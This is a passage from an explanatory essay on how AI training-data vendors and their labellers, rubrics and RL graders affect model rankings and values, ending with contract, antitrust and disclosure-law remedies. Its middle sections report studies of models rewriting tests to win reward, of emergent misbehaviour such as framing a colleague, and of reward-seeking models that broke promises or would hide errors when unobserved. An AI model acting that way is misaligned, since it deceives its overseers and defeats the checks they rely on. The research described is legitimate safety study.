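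Meta partly owns Scale, so Scale might be expected to favour Meta's models. A few public results give a rough idea of whether it does. In October, Meta's models led five of the 17 Scale leaderboards whose leaders are known, as many as Anthropic's did. They also took all three top places in finance, law and crisis support. Some other companies ranked Meta's models highly too, which makes Scale's results look less suspicious. Vals AI, in which Meta has no stake, had three Meta models at the top of TaxEval. Mercor put Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 first on one of Scale's own coding tests, on which Scale had ranked Claude Opus 5 first. However, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 only fifth on its version of GDPval.

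The other vendors don't show obvious favouritism either. Mercor built an engineering test in partnership with Google, and Google's best model came fourth. OpenAI stopped buying from Surge in 2025, yet its GPT-5.6 Sol finished 0.1 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5, on an index combining eight of Surge's benchmarks. These results give no reason to think that vendors routinely sell places on their leaderboards, though the sample is small and a vendor could favour a customer on one test while treating everybody fairly on the rest.

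### What would reveal a biased ranking

Hidden questions protect a test from memorisation, but a lab being tested may still have access to them. Scale AI's *Leaderboards* once claimed that its private datasets "can't be gamed", yet the lab that paid for FrontierMath's private problems could read them. Hidden questions also make it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes. Scale keeps a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam to check whether models have memorised the public ones, but it doesn't report the models' scores on the private set.

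Mercor tries something similar by adding new tasks to well-known public tests. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 95.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 86.6%. On Mercor's extended version, Sonnet leads with 73.0% to GPT's 67.7%. GPT's training data may have included more of the public questions, or the new tasks may happen to suit Claude. To find out which, someone other than Mercor would have to write a third set of tasks.

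Public tasks let anyone look for errors and unfair criteria. Surge has released its tax tasks, and Bennett and colleagues released the revised APEX-Agents with the software for running it. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outsider examined Datacurve's replacement for Scale's test, but checked the originality of only one of its 113 tasks. But publishing tasks also lets labs train on them.

Outside replication can reveal invented or carelessly measured scores. It also shows how much scores depend on the setup. Claude Opus 5 scored 63% on Scale's code-understanding test when Scale ran it in Anthropic's own coding tool, but 50% when Mercor ran it in a simple agent that it used for every model. But replication can't reveal a bad test. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reproduced OpenAI's reported numbers for GPT-5.4 on a benchmark that turned out to be about 30% broken.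 Some apparent confirmation is also just copied from the vendor, as in Epoch AI's *GDP.pdf*, which plots scores taken directly from Surge's leaderboard.

If vendors disclosed their customers, readers would know which results to examine most closely. Researchers could also do the missing study of whether vendors favour their customers in rankings, though disclosure alone wouldn't show that a ranking was fair.

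The labs may be the best protection against favouritism. Each has its own model's answers and the money to rerun a test, and would gladly expose a rival's undeserved first place. A vendor caught cheating for one lab would risk its sales to the others, much as DeAngelo argued about auditors. This threat does less to deter vendors from making tests needlessly hard for everyone, because no lab loses its place to a rival. Labs would object only if they noticed that they were paying to fix a weakness that hardly mattered.

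### Why rubrics are harder to check

It is much easier to find out whether a vendor measures models independently than whether it decides for itself what a good answer is. A ranking is a public claim about models that other people can usually test. If Surge says Claude is best at tax work, a rival vendor can write its own tax assignments, run the same models and publish a different result.

Normally, only the vendor and the lab see a training rubric. The lab may use only part of it, mixed with data from other sources, so outsiders can't infer the rubric from the finished model. Even someone who obtained the rubric couldn't tell whether a doctor chose its weights or the lab asked for them. Rival labs have no reason to investigate, since another lab's rubric doesn't lower their rank on any leaderboard.

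Anyone who wants to check a ranking still needs access to the models. Datacurve lost 73 of its 2,260 runs of Claude Fable 5 when a US government directive suspended access partway through, according to *DeepSWE v1.1*. The loss hardly affected the result, but a lab could refuse access altogether to keep its model out of a test it expected the model to do badly on.

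## How labelling could shape a model's values

A rubric that outsiders never see can affect how a model treats its users. Training gives a model skills and also affects what it does when two good aims conflict, such as finishing a task and keeping a promise, or comforting a patient and warning her. For practical purposes, a model's values are the choices it tends to make in such conflicts.

A model learns what to treat as good from labels and scorers. The labs set the criteria for both, and vendors that depend on the labs won't resist. A few companies' preferences could therefore enter models used worldwide without any outside check. Brinsa (2026) similarly complains in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* that a handful of private companies increasingly decide what counts as success, mostly out of sight.

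Parts of this argument are well supported. Labels change a model's behaviour, which is why labs buy them, and labs usually write the criteria for custom data. The claim that vendors won't resist has less support because it is inferred from their incentives, not from a known case in which a vendor filled an order it thought harmful.

Another problem with the argument is that only some of a model's values are chosen by anybody. xAI chose the unqualified answer about racism that it wanted from Grok, and a vendor hired to do that work could have refused. But OpenAI apparently accidentally taught InstructGPT to hedge on easy questions, through a loose instruction about humility. Nobody had asked for that hedging, so no vendor could have refused to teach it.

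### Who the labellers are

Labellers' opinions can give a model values that nobody chose. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs survey questions and compared their answers with those of the American public. Four were base models, trained only on internet text, and five had also been trained on human feedback. The models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change, and some of those trained on feedback leaned left.

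The study doesn't show that the labellers caused the lean. The companies that collected the feedback also chose the prompts and wrote the instructions, and the prompts or instructions could have had the same effect. All nine models are also now obsolete.

To separate the labellers' influence from the company's, researchers need to know who gave each label. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants include samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States, and the project sought out controversial subjects on which cultures differ.

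*PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study models tuned to individual users, describes how it was collected. Participants from 75 countries first wrote two to five sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. They then asked a question of their own, rated replies from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they rated highest.

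An invented example shows why such profiles matter. A family wants to keep a diagnosis from an elderly patient, and a chatbot can either support them or urge them to tell her. Suppose 70% of labellers from one country prefer the supportive answer, and 30% of those from another do. If 60% of the vendor's workforce comes from the first country and the rest from the second, 54% of the labels favour supporting the family. If 40% comes from the first, the figure drops to 46%, and a reward model trained on the labels scores the other answer higher, even though the lab's guidelines are the same.

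Training can also exaggerate a narrow majority. A 54% preference gives the two answers scores about 0.16 apart. In the standard method, a fully trained model's odds of giving one answer rather than the other equal its starting odds multiplied by

exp(gap / β)

where β measures how firmly the lab holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the model started with no preference and β is 0.1, it will support the family about 83% of the time. If β is 0.05, it will do so 96% of the time. The 46% of labellers who disagreed would hardly see their view in the finished model.

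Replacing the labellers with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and AI judges matched the human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even though the answers were of similar overall quality. The researchers blame the common assumption that everyone agrees on what a good answer is.

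A vendor can influence a model's values without meaning to. A lab that orders work from 300 doctors may not specify where they should have trained, so the vendor will probably recruit whoever is available at the right price. If the doctors' countries differ over how much to tell a patient, recruiting on price can also affect which view the model learns.

### The preference for agreeable answers

Some preferences are so common that a more varied group of labellers wouldn't remove them from the data. People like answers that agree with them, and a model trained on their preferences may learn sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

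*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that, other things being equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs. It used a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. The researchers described each pair of answers with 23 features, including whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the choice from those features. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, nearly as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%).

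More recent work suggests that this effect is smaller and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets using a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. The largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. A separate study by Cheng and colleagues, cited in the paper, found that preferred answers were slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones across four datasets.

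A small difference can still matter because training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. But this evidence doesn't support the claim that human labels always teach flattery. It would be useful for a model to learn to agree mainly when agreement is warranted.

The labelling procedure also affects the result, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization*. If a user says that antibiotics cure flu, a hurried labeller may prefer the friendly answer that agrees. A guideline could tell labellers to check the claim before rating the answers, and an expert's rubric could give 10 points for correcting it. The move from preference data to rubrics may therefore have reduced the problem in subjects where experts can say what is true. It would help less with a user who wants to hear that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault.

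Labs have a reason to leave some sycophancy in their models. Cheng and colleagues also found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships, so a less flattering chatbot might lose users. A lab that measures sycophancy and leaves it alone has chosen to keep it, even though it may have entered the model by accident.

### Scorers that a model can cheat

RL environments replace the labeller's judgement with an automatic grader, which has its own weaknesses. If a coding environment rewards a model whenever a set of tests passes, the model can get the reward by rewriting the tests instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking, and for a long time it seemed mainly a waste of training.

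In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that cheating in training can lead models to misbehave in unrelated tests. Their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used coding environments from Anthropic's real training. The models learned about possible cheats either from a prompt or from synthetic documents, which are invented articles and papers that describe the cheats as if they were common knowledge.

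Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly, because they had neither Claude nor Anthropic's environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two Olmo and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They trained the models on programming problems that allowed three different cheats. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat under most settings.

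In the other version, the models trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents and got no hints in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, while neither GPT-OSS model did. In one of the later tests, the models could frame a colleague. The smaller Olmo model did so 65% of the time in one training run and 39% in another, and the larger one did so 25% and 15% of the time.

Cheating appeared fairly reliably, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The larger Olmo model became significantly more misaligned than a comparison model that had the same training but no opportunity to cheat. The increase was less certain in the run that produced the 65% figure, because its comparison model also drifted towards misbehaviour. Training on the documents alone made two of the four models worse before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened at Anthropic. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally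 combined the two versions, one GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

A lab that buys environments should still take the risk seriously, because a faulty grader wastes computing power and may also teach the model that cheating is rewarded. But every training problem in the reproduction allowed cheating, whereas a lab might buy 10,000 tasks of which only 100 have weak graders. Neither experiment shows how many faulty tasks it takes to change a model's behaviour elsewhere.

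Nobody orders this effect. Lab and vendor would both prefer a grader that works, and neither wants a model that frames colleagues.

### Models that follow the grader

Even a good grader could teach a model to care about the wrong thing. A model may tell the truth because its developers want it to, or because it expects a grader to reward the truth. Researchers call the second tendency reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as graders reward what developers want.

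*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to tell these models apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader liked one style of code and OpenAI's leadership liked another. The other set swapped these preferences. If each copy switches to the style that the grader liked in its documents, the model is following the grader.

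The team applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. At each stage they made 36 copies of the model, one for each combination of three points of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions. On average across 14 tests, copies from later stages sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of these other authorities, the copies' choices changed much less over the course of training.

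They then tried the method on honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often models from an early and a late stage broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
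|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A lab that tested the models only under that belief would have concluded that training had improved the model's character.

Learning to cheat seems to make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes about its grader. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of GPT-OSS that tampered with its tests. On one of the coding-style measures, beliefs about the grader changed the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the figure rose only from 2 points in the original to 15 in a cheating version.

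The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker or uncertain on two of the four main tests. In a first attempt to repeat the result on another model, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's to produce the effect, but the failed replication is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning makes models reward-seeking.

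Other companies' models have shown signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading in those episodes.

If a model becomes reward-seeking, even a carefully built environment may not have the effect the vendor intended. Suppose a vendor's accountants build a task whose grader rewards a model for admitting that two sets of figures don't match. One model might learn to be candid about its mistakes, but a reward-seeking model might learn only that this grader checks for candour, and hide a discrepancy when it thinks nobody is checking.

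### The effect of variety

Labs buy many kinds of environment because they want models that can do many kinds of work, but this variety may also encourage models to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026 with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

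The essay *Physics of RL* presents an earlier and much simpler model that helps explain the reasoning. An AI can succeed at a task by learning the task itself or by working out what the grader wants. Skill with spreadsheets doesn't help much with refund requests, but a habit of thinking about the grader might help with both.

In a made-up example, a model's attempts succeed 60% of the time when it thinks about the grader and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Each round of training then multiplies the odds that the model thinks about the grader by 1.2. At the start, it thinks about the grader in 1% of its attempts, and the lab can afford 40 rounds.

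If all 40 rounds use one environment, the model might learn the task so well in the first 10 that thinking about the grader no longer helps. The share of attempts in which it thinks about the grader then stops growing at about 6%. If the lab instead divides the 40 rounds among four unrelated environments, the model has to learn each task separately, so thinking about the grader keeps helping throughout, and the model ends up doing it in 94% of attempts.

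This depends on generous assumptions: that the habit gives an advantage at the start, carries over fully from one environment to the next, and has no downside. Readers of the essay pointed out that ordinary abilities such as arithmetic carry over too, and that a model might do better to keep improving at the task itself. *Physics of RL* calls its assumptions partly unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them.

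If the prediction holds for frontier training, checking each environment separately won't be enough. Even if ten vendors each delivered a faultless environment, training on all ten could still make the model more reward-seeking. The lab can't easily avoid this by buying less variety, because a model trained on only one kind of task is less useful. Only the lab sees the whole mixture, so no vendor could detect the problem from the environments it supplies.

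### Similar answers from different labs

Shared vendors could also give rival models the same values. If several labs bought one medical dataset that favoured reassurance over warnings, patients would get similar advice from each lab's model. A supplier could also deliberately plant a harmful behaviour in its data, and selling the same data to several labs would spread it to all of them.

Models from different companies give similar answers to some open-ended questions. Jiang and colleagues took 100 questions with many possible good answers and had each model answer every question 50 times. They used software to convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how similar the answers were. Answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, from companies on different continents, used some identical phrases to advertise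 a phone case.

The evidence for a common "hivemind" is weaker than these figures suggest. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that two answers to the same question will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity, a level that the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs from the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. But nobody has measured how similar the answers would be if people answered the same questions.

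The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time, which most models answered by comparing time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5% of 750 answers from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. It appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study's open-weight models. The three frontier labs' answers therefore varied more, even though these labs buy from several of the same firms, which suggests that shared vendors are not the main cause of the similarity. This is only weak evidence, because the two groups of models differed in age, the prompts were worded slightly differently, and some of the newer models offered several metaphors at once.

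Shared web text and copying between labs seem at least as likely to explain the models' preference for the river, and both can also make models' abilities alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data pipelines or contamination from AI-written text may be responsible, but say the causes are unclear because companies keep their training secret. Testing base models would help, because if they already preferred the river as strongly as the finished models do, post-training data couldn't be the main reason.

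A shared metaphor is also weak evidence of shared values. Two models could both compare time to a river and still disagree about whether to tell a patient the truth. To show that a vendor had spread a value, researchers would need to find the same unusual choice in models trained on its data but not in other models.

### Values that labs write down

Vendors may no longer have much influence on a model's values, because the labs increasingly choose these themselves and publish them. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

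A lab can use a method like Constitutional AI to train a model on such a document without many outside labels. At the prices given earlier, $1 million would buy at most a million human preferences, but more than 100 million AI preferences.

Labs also design training data to instil particular traits. The RLHF Book lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* describes this as ordinary post-training with the narrower aim of giving a model stable traits, values and manners. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had mixed a small amount of such data into a wider training run, using realistic situations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on dozens of other tests, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice, and became harder to push towards harmful behaviour. It improved even when all the trait data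 came from a single field.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* contrasts this approach with Anthropic's constitutional method. The lab chooses the values in both. If a small amount of a lab's own data can affect a model's behaviour this widely, a vendor's thousands of tax and contract tasks may have little lasting effect on the model's character.

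The arrangement also benefits the public, because anyone can read the Model Spec, point out when a model breaks it, and argue for a different rule. The public had no such way to examine or challenge the private opinions of InstructGPT's labellers. A vendor that quietly replaced the published values with its own would make the lab less accountable.

This is a good answer to the fear that vendors secretly determine what models value. It doesn't answer the complaint that a few companies decide what models value, because it depends on the labs keeping that power. Publication lets outsiders criticise a lab's choices but gives them no say in them.

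Written values also can't cover effects that nobody intended. OpenAI presumably never wanted o3 to break promises for a grade. Later safety training may have corrected this, but Højmark and colleagues warn that such training could teach a reward-seeking model how to satisfy safety graders without changing its aims. They cite earlier work in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

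Anthropic's assessment of the misaligned behaviour behind cybersecurity incidents partly supports both sides. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased in successive production models, and it suspects that better RL and alignment environments were the reason. A lab can apparently correct some unwanted habits by changing its environments. But Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how serious the misalignment was, even though the company had written down how it wanted Claude to behave long before.

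Values are also hard to separate from skills. An environment that teaches a model to prepare accounts also has to score what the model does when it can't make the figures balance. If inventing a correction earns full marks and admitting that they don't balance earns none, the environment teaches the model to be dishonest, even though the lab bought it to improve the model's accounting.

The labs don't disclose enough to show how much vendors' labels still matter. Their public documents describe how a model should behave, but not how much of its training comes from people, AI judges or bought environments. Publishing those shares wouldn't settle the question either. OpenAI's trait data was a small part of its training run but had wide effects, so a small share of human labels could also have a large influence. An AI judge may also carry over preferences it learned from human labellers, which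 a count of human labels would miss.

### What an independent vendor would change

A vendor's dependence matters most when the lab wants something that would hurt other people, such as a training environment that rewards a model for being stingy with refunds. A vendor that could afford to lose the lab's business might refuse the order. The lab could then build the environment itself, so the refusal would probably delay the lab rather than stop it, though the lab would still have to find people willing to do the work.

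A vendor's dependence on one lab can make faulty graders more likely. Even a dependent vendor wants its graders to work, because its customer does too. But a lab in a hurry may ask the vendor to skip a review, and a vendor with one big customer may not feel able to refuse. If the vendor discovers after delivery that a model can pass by rewriting the test files, it may keep quiet for fear of losing its main account, even though the lab would want to know.

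Independence would do little to change labellers' opinions or their preference for answers that agree with them. An independent vendor would still hire people with opinions, and its idea of a balanced workforce might be no better than the lab's. Dependence could even help if a lab decided to reduce sycophancy and told its vendors to have labellers check every claim. A dependent vendor would have a strong reason to comply, while a more independent one might object to the extra cost.

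Reward-seeking would also persist, because it develops during the lab's own training. A vendor could make its graders harder to cheat, but it doesn't control how long the model trains, what other environments the lab uses or what safety training follows.

Labs' use of the same data suppliers could become a bigger problem if vendors were more independent. The most practical way for a vendor to stop relying on one lab is to design its own products and sell them to many labs. A mistake in a popular off-the-shelf dataset could then affect all of those labs' models, rather than just one lab's, as with a custom dataset.

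## Measures that could protect independence

Selling the same data to many labs is one way for a vendor to become more independent. Vendors, labs and governments can also take other measures, but most of these protect only one or two kinds of independence and have their own drawbacks.

### Contracts and customers

| Measure | What it protects | Who pays | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More customers outside the frontier labs | revenue | vendor | Mercor forecasts it |
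| Cap on one customer's share | revenue | vendor, in lost orders | none apparent |
| Long contract with a cancellation fee | revenue | lab | uncommon, judging by Innodata's terms |
| Vendor keeps ownership of off-the-shelf data | revenue, specification | vendor, in advance | common |
| Separate teams for rival customers | confidentiality | vendor | Mercor, for some exclusive work |

Finding more customers is the easiest of these measures to justify to investors, because it also makes the vendor bigger. Capping the share of revenue that comes from one customer makes the vendor smaller. Innodata's largest customer paid it about $146 million in 2025, and everyone else paid about $106 million. To hold that customer to 15% of revenue, the level at which the accountants' code starts to restrict an auditor, Innodata could have accepted only $19 million of its orders. It would have turned away $127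 million, half of its revenue, to avoid the risk of the customer withdrawing that money later.

A cancellation fee is cheaper for the vendor. In the earlier hold-up example, the vendor had already spent $3 million on tools for one lab, so it was better off accepting any price above the $20 million it owed contractors. If the lab must pay a fee F to cancel, the vendor can refuse any price below $20 million plus F. A $3 million fee protects the vendor's spending on tools, and a $6 million fee also protects its profit. The lab could still leave the price unchanged and demand looser rubrics, unless the contract treated that as a cancellation.

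Labs sign long-term deals for other kinds of data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists an agreement between OpenAI and the publisher News Corp worth more than $250 million over five years. But a news archive already exists, whereas a lab buying labelling work can't know which skills its model will lack in three years. A lab would probably find it easier to promise a vendor a minimum amount of work than particular orders.

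Under most of the licences that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe, the seller keeps ownership and can serve several buyers at once. A vendor with off-the-shelf data can sell to several labs this way, which gives it other sources of income and control over the data's design. But buyers can't judge data without examining it, and once they have examined it they can copy it, a problem Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox. A vendor could keep an environment on its own servers and let the lab's model try it there, but then the lab would have to expose an unreleased model to the vendor.

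The form of payment also affects independence. News Corp takes part of its fee as credits for OpenAI's models, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that such credits make it hard for a seller to leave the lab, because the seller builds its own systems around the lab's models. A data vendor that accepted credits would become more dependent on the lab even if its customers stayed the same.

Separate teams can keep details of one lab's orders from the people who serve another. Separate subsidiaries didn't stop Indian rating agencies from favouring their consulting clients, but secrecy is easier to check than favouritism. An outside auditor can see who opened which files, though not what a sales manager remembers. But strict separation also stops a vendor from using what it learned on one project to improve the next, and labs hire experienced vendors partly for that knowledge.

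Labs protect themselves by buying from several vendors, which makes it less risky for a vendor to object but easier for the lab to ignore the objection. Suppose four labs each spend $100 million a year and there are four vendors. If each lab uses a different vendor, every vendor would collapse without its customer, but no lab could easily replace a vendor that refused an order. If each lab splits its spending equally among the four, a vendor that loses one lab loses only a quarter of its revenue, but that lab has three other vendors that already know its standards.

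### Giving experts a way to object

These protections don't guarantee a vendor's doctors and lawyers any say over the guidelines they apply. A contract could give them the right to record an objection. A doctor who thought a guideline dangerous would write down why, the vendor would have to pass the objection to the lab, and the lab would have to reply in writing. The lab could still overrule the doctor, but it couldn't later deny having been warned.

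A contract clause obliging the vendor to forward every objection to the lab might help most with objections that a cautious vendor would otherwise withhold, because forwarding one would no longer be a sign of disloyalty. The clause would take up a few hours of the lab's time. The greater drawback is that a court could order the lab to hand over the record of objections, which may be why no lab or vendor is publicly known to have agreed to such a clause. OpenAI's chat room for InstructGPT's labellers was a modest step in this direction, though its purpose was to clear up unclear cases.

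Contractors could also report harmful instructions to someone outside the firm. In August 2026 the European Commission opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). A vendor's contractors may well qualify. But some harmful instructions don't break the EU's AI Act. For example, building an environment that trains a model to be stingy with refunds probably doesn't. Contractors who don't know which lab they are working for would also struggle to identify it in a report.

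Sourcing standards deal mainly with pay and working conditions, but some also cover communication. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, has published guidelines for buying data work. Under these guidelines, the buyer should pay at least a local living wage, test the instructions in a pilot, and give workers a regular way to raise problems. The buyer bears most of the cost. DeepMind worked with the Partnership to adopt the guidelines and published an account of this in 2022. The guidelines help workers report that an instruction is confusing, and perhaps that it is wrong, but the buyer doesn't have to change it.

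Workers also need to be able to object without losing their income. Fairwork, a research project based partly at Oxford University, scores online work platforms out of ten for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. In 2023 it gave one point to Remotasks, a platform that Scale AI owned. That score is old and covers lower-paid work than writing rubrics as a surgeon, so it is weak evidence of how today's experts are treated.

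Organised workers can sometimes get better terms. Of 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven paid the people who created the data. Journalists at *Le Monde* were among those paid, and got a quarter of the revenue through their union. Labelling contractors are paid, but they work alone, often for several platforms, and seldom know one another. That makes it hard for them to refuse a guideline together.

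Most labelling guidelines are now secret, and publishing them would let outsiders object as well. Even among open models, none had been released with fully open human preference data as of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A lab worried about competitors could publish only the parts that affect other people, such as the relative weight of reassurance and warnings in a medical rubric, and keep its spreadsheet tasks secret.

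### Reviewing minority stakes

Governments can already protect ownership independence through competition authorities, which can examine a customer's purchase of its supplier. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) points out that two sections of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, also apply to deals that don't transfer control, though regulators have rarely used them that way. One section covers acquisitions, and the other covers people who sit on the boards of competing companies. The second may not apply to Alexandr Wang's seat on Scale's board, since Meta is mainly Scale's customer rather than its competitor.

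In August 2025 twelve campaign groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Meta's stake in Scale AI. Their letter, Public Knowledge's *Investigate Meta’s de facto vertical acquisition of Scale AI* (2025), relies on the merger guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2023. Guideline 11 warns that a minority investor may influence a company's decisions, see competitors' sensitive information, or have less reason to compete hard. The groups argued mainly that Meta could deny rivals Scale's services or raise their price, and that it could learn the rivals' plans.

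The accusation about secrets is stronger than the one about withholding Scale's work from rivals. Rivals could quickly turn to other vendors such as Surge AI, so Meta could hardly have crippled them that way. But a board seat gives the kind of access to secrets that Guideline 11 describes, whether or not the shares carry votes.

Non-voting shares still make an antitrust case harder to win. In Stanford CIS's *Meta's $14.8 billion Scale AI deal latest test of AI partnerships*, David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, said they gave Meta "a lot of protection", though the FTC could still review the deal. Similar cases also favoured Meta. InnovationAus' *Meta’s US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships* reported in June 2025 that an Amazon deal had closed without further action, and that the FTC had taken no enforcement action over Microsoft's arrangement with the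 start-up Inflection more than a year after its first inquiry. The FTC declined to comment on Meta's purchase, and no official review appears to have been announced since.

An authority that did intervene could order Meta to sell its shares, or take the milder steps of removing Wang from the board and barring Meta from seeing customers' orders. The burden would fall mostly on the investor, and also on founders who hope to sell to a lab one day. The benefit would be limited because Scale's largest customers had left or were leaving within two weeks, long before any review could have finished. An order made now would mostly protect secrets that the labs have already moved elsewhere.

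### What disclosure laws reveal

Laws on training data might show the public how a vendor's data affects a model, which merger control can't do. Two such laws are now in force in the West. One of them, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in, which covers every stage of training, including the alignment of a finished model.

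The form places data made for a lab by hired people under "other sources". The lab ticks a box and describes the data in its own words, but does not have to name the vendor, describe the labellers or publish the guidelines. Ready-made data probably belongs under private datasets from third parties. The lab must name these datasets only if they are already publicly known. Otherwise, it gives a general description of their content.

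The rules for AI-generated data are stricter. A lab must name any general-purpose model on the market whose output or feedback it trains on. It would therefore have to name a rival's chatbot that replaced Surge's raters, even though it doesn't have to name Surge when it uses those raters.

Open Future's *AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024), a proposal from campaigners, was stricter than the form the Commission adopted. Developers would have reported how they labelled their data and checked the labels and, if they used crowdsourcing, how the workers were recruited and what task they were given. The details about crowdworkers would have helped outsiders judge whether a model's opinions came from its labellers. According to the Commission's notice, the final form is meant to balance openness against trade secrets, including exactly how developers select data and train their models.

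Labs have used this freedom to say little about data from vendors. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has two sentences on it. The first begins "OpenAI and our vendors create data to help our models improve", and the second mentions professionals who made data resembling real office work. The same two sentences appear in the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), although that model came out almost nine months earlier.

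The entry for Claude Opus 5 is even less informative. Under "other sources", Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) mentions only physical texts that the company acquired. It lists preference data among the types of content used, once for text and once for images, without indicating whether people or models supplied the preferences. Anthropic also identifies the models that generated its synthetic data only by broad type, although the form calls for their names.

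Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grade these documents and are unimpressed. By early December, their *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and listed 46 other models that seemed to need one. It gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 a C, and gave both a D+ for usefulness. Pleias, a small French developer, got the top grade on both measures. The grades cover the whole form, and much of the researchers' criticism concerns copyright and web scraping, so a lab could improve its grade considerably without revealing anything about its vendors.

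The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than thirty providers and that some concerned copyright and missing summaries. The office can force a lab to fill in the summary form properly, but the form doesn't require the lab to name its vendors.

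California's law, AB 2013, appears more demanding. The enacted text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* requires a developer to post a high-level summary of the datasets used for initial training and fine-tuning. The summary must include the datasets' "sources or owners", the types of labels and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. But a lab usually owns the custom data it orders, so it could name itself as the owner and leave out the vendor.

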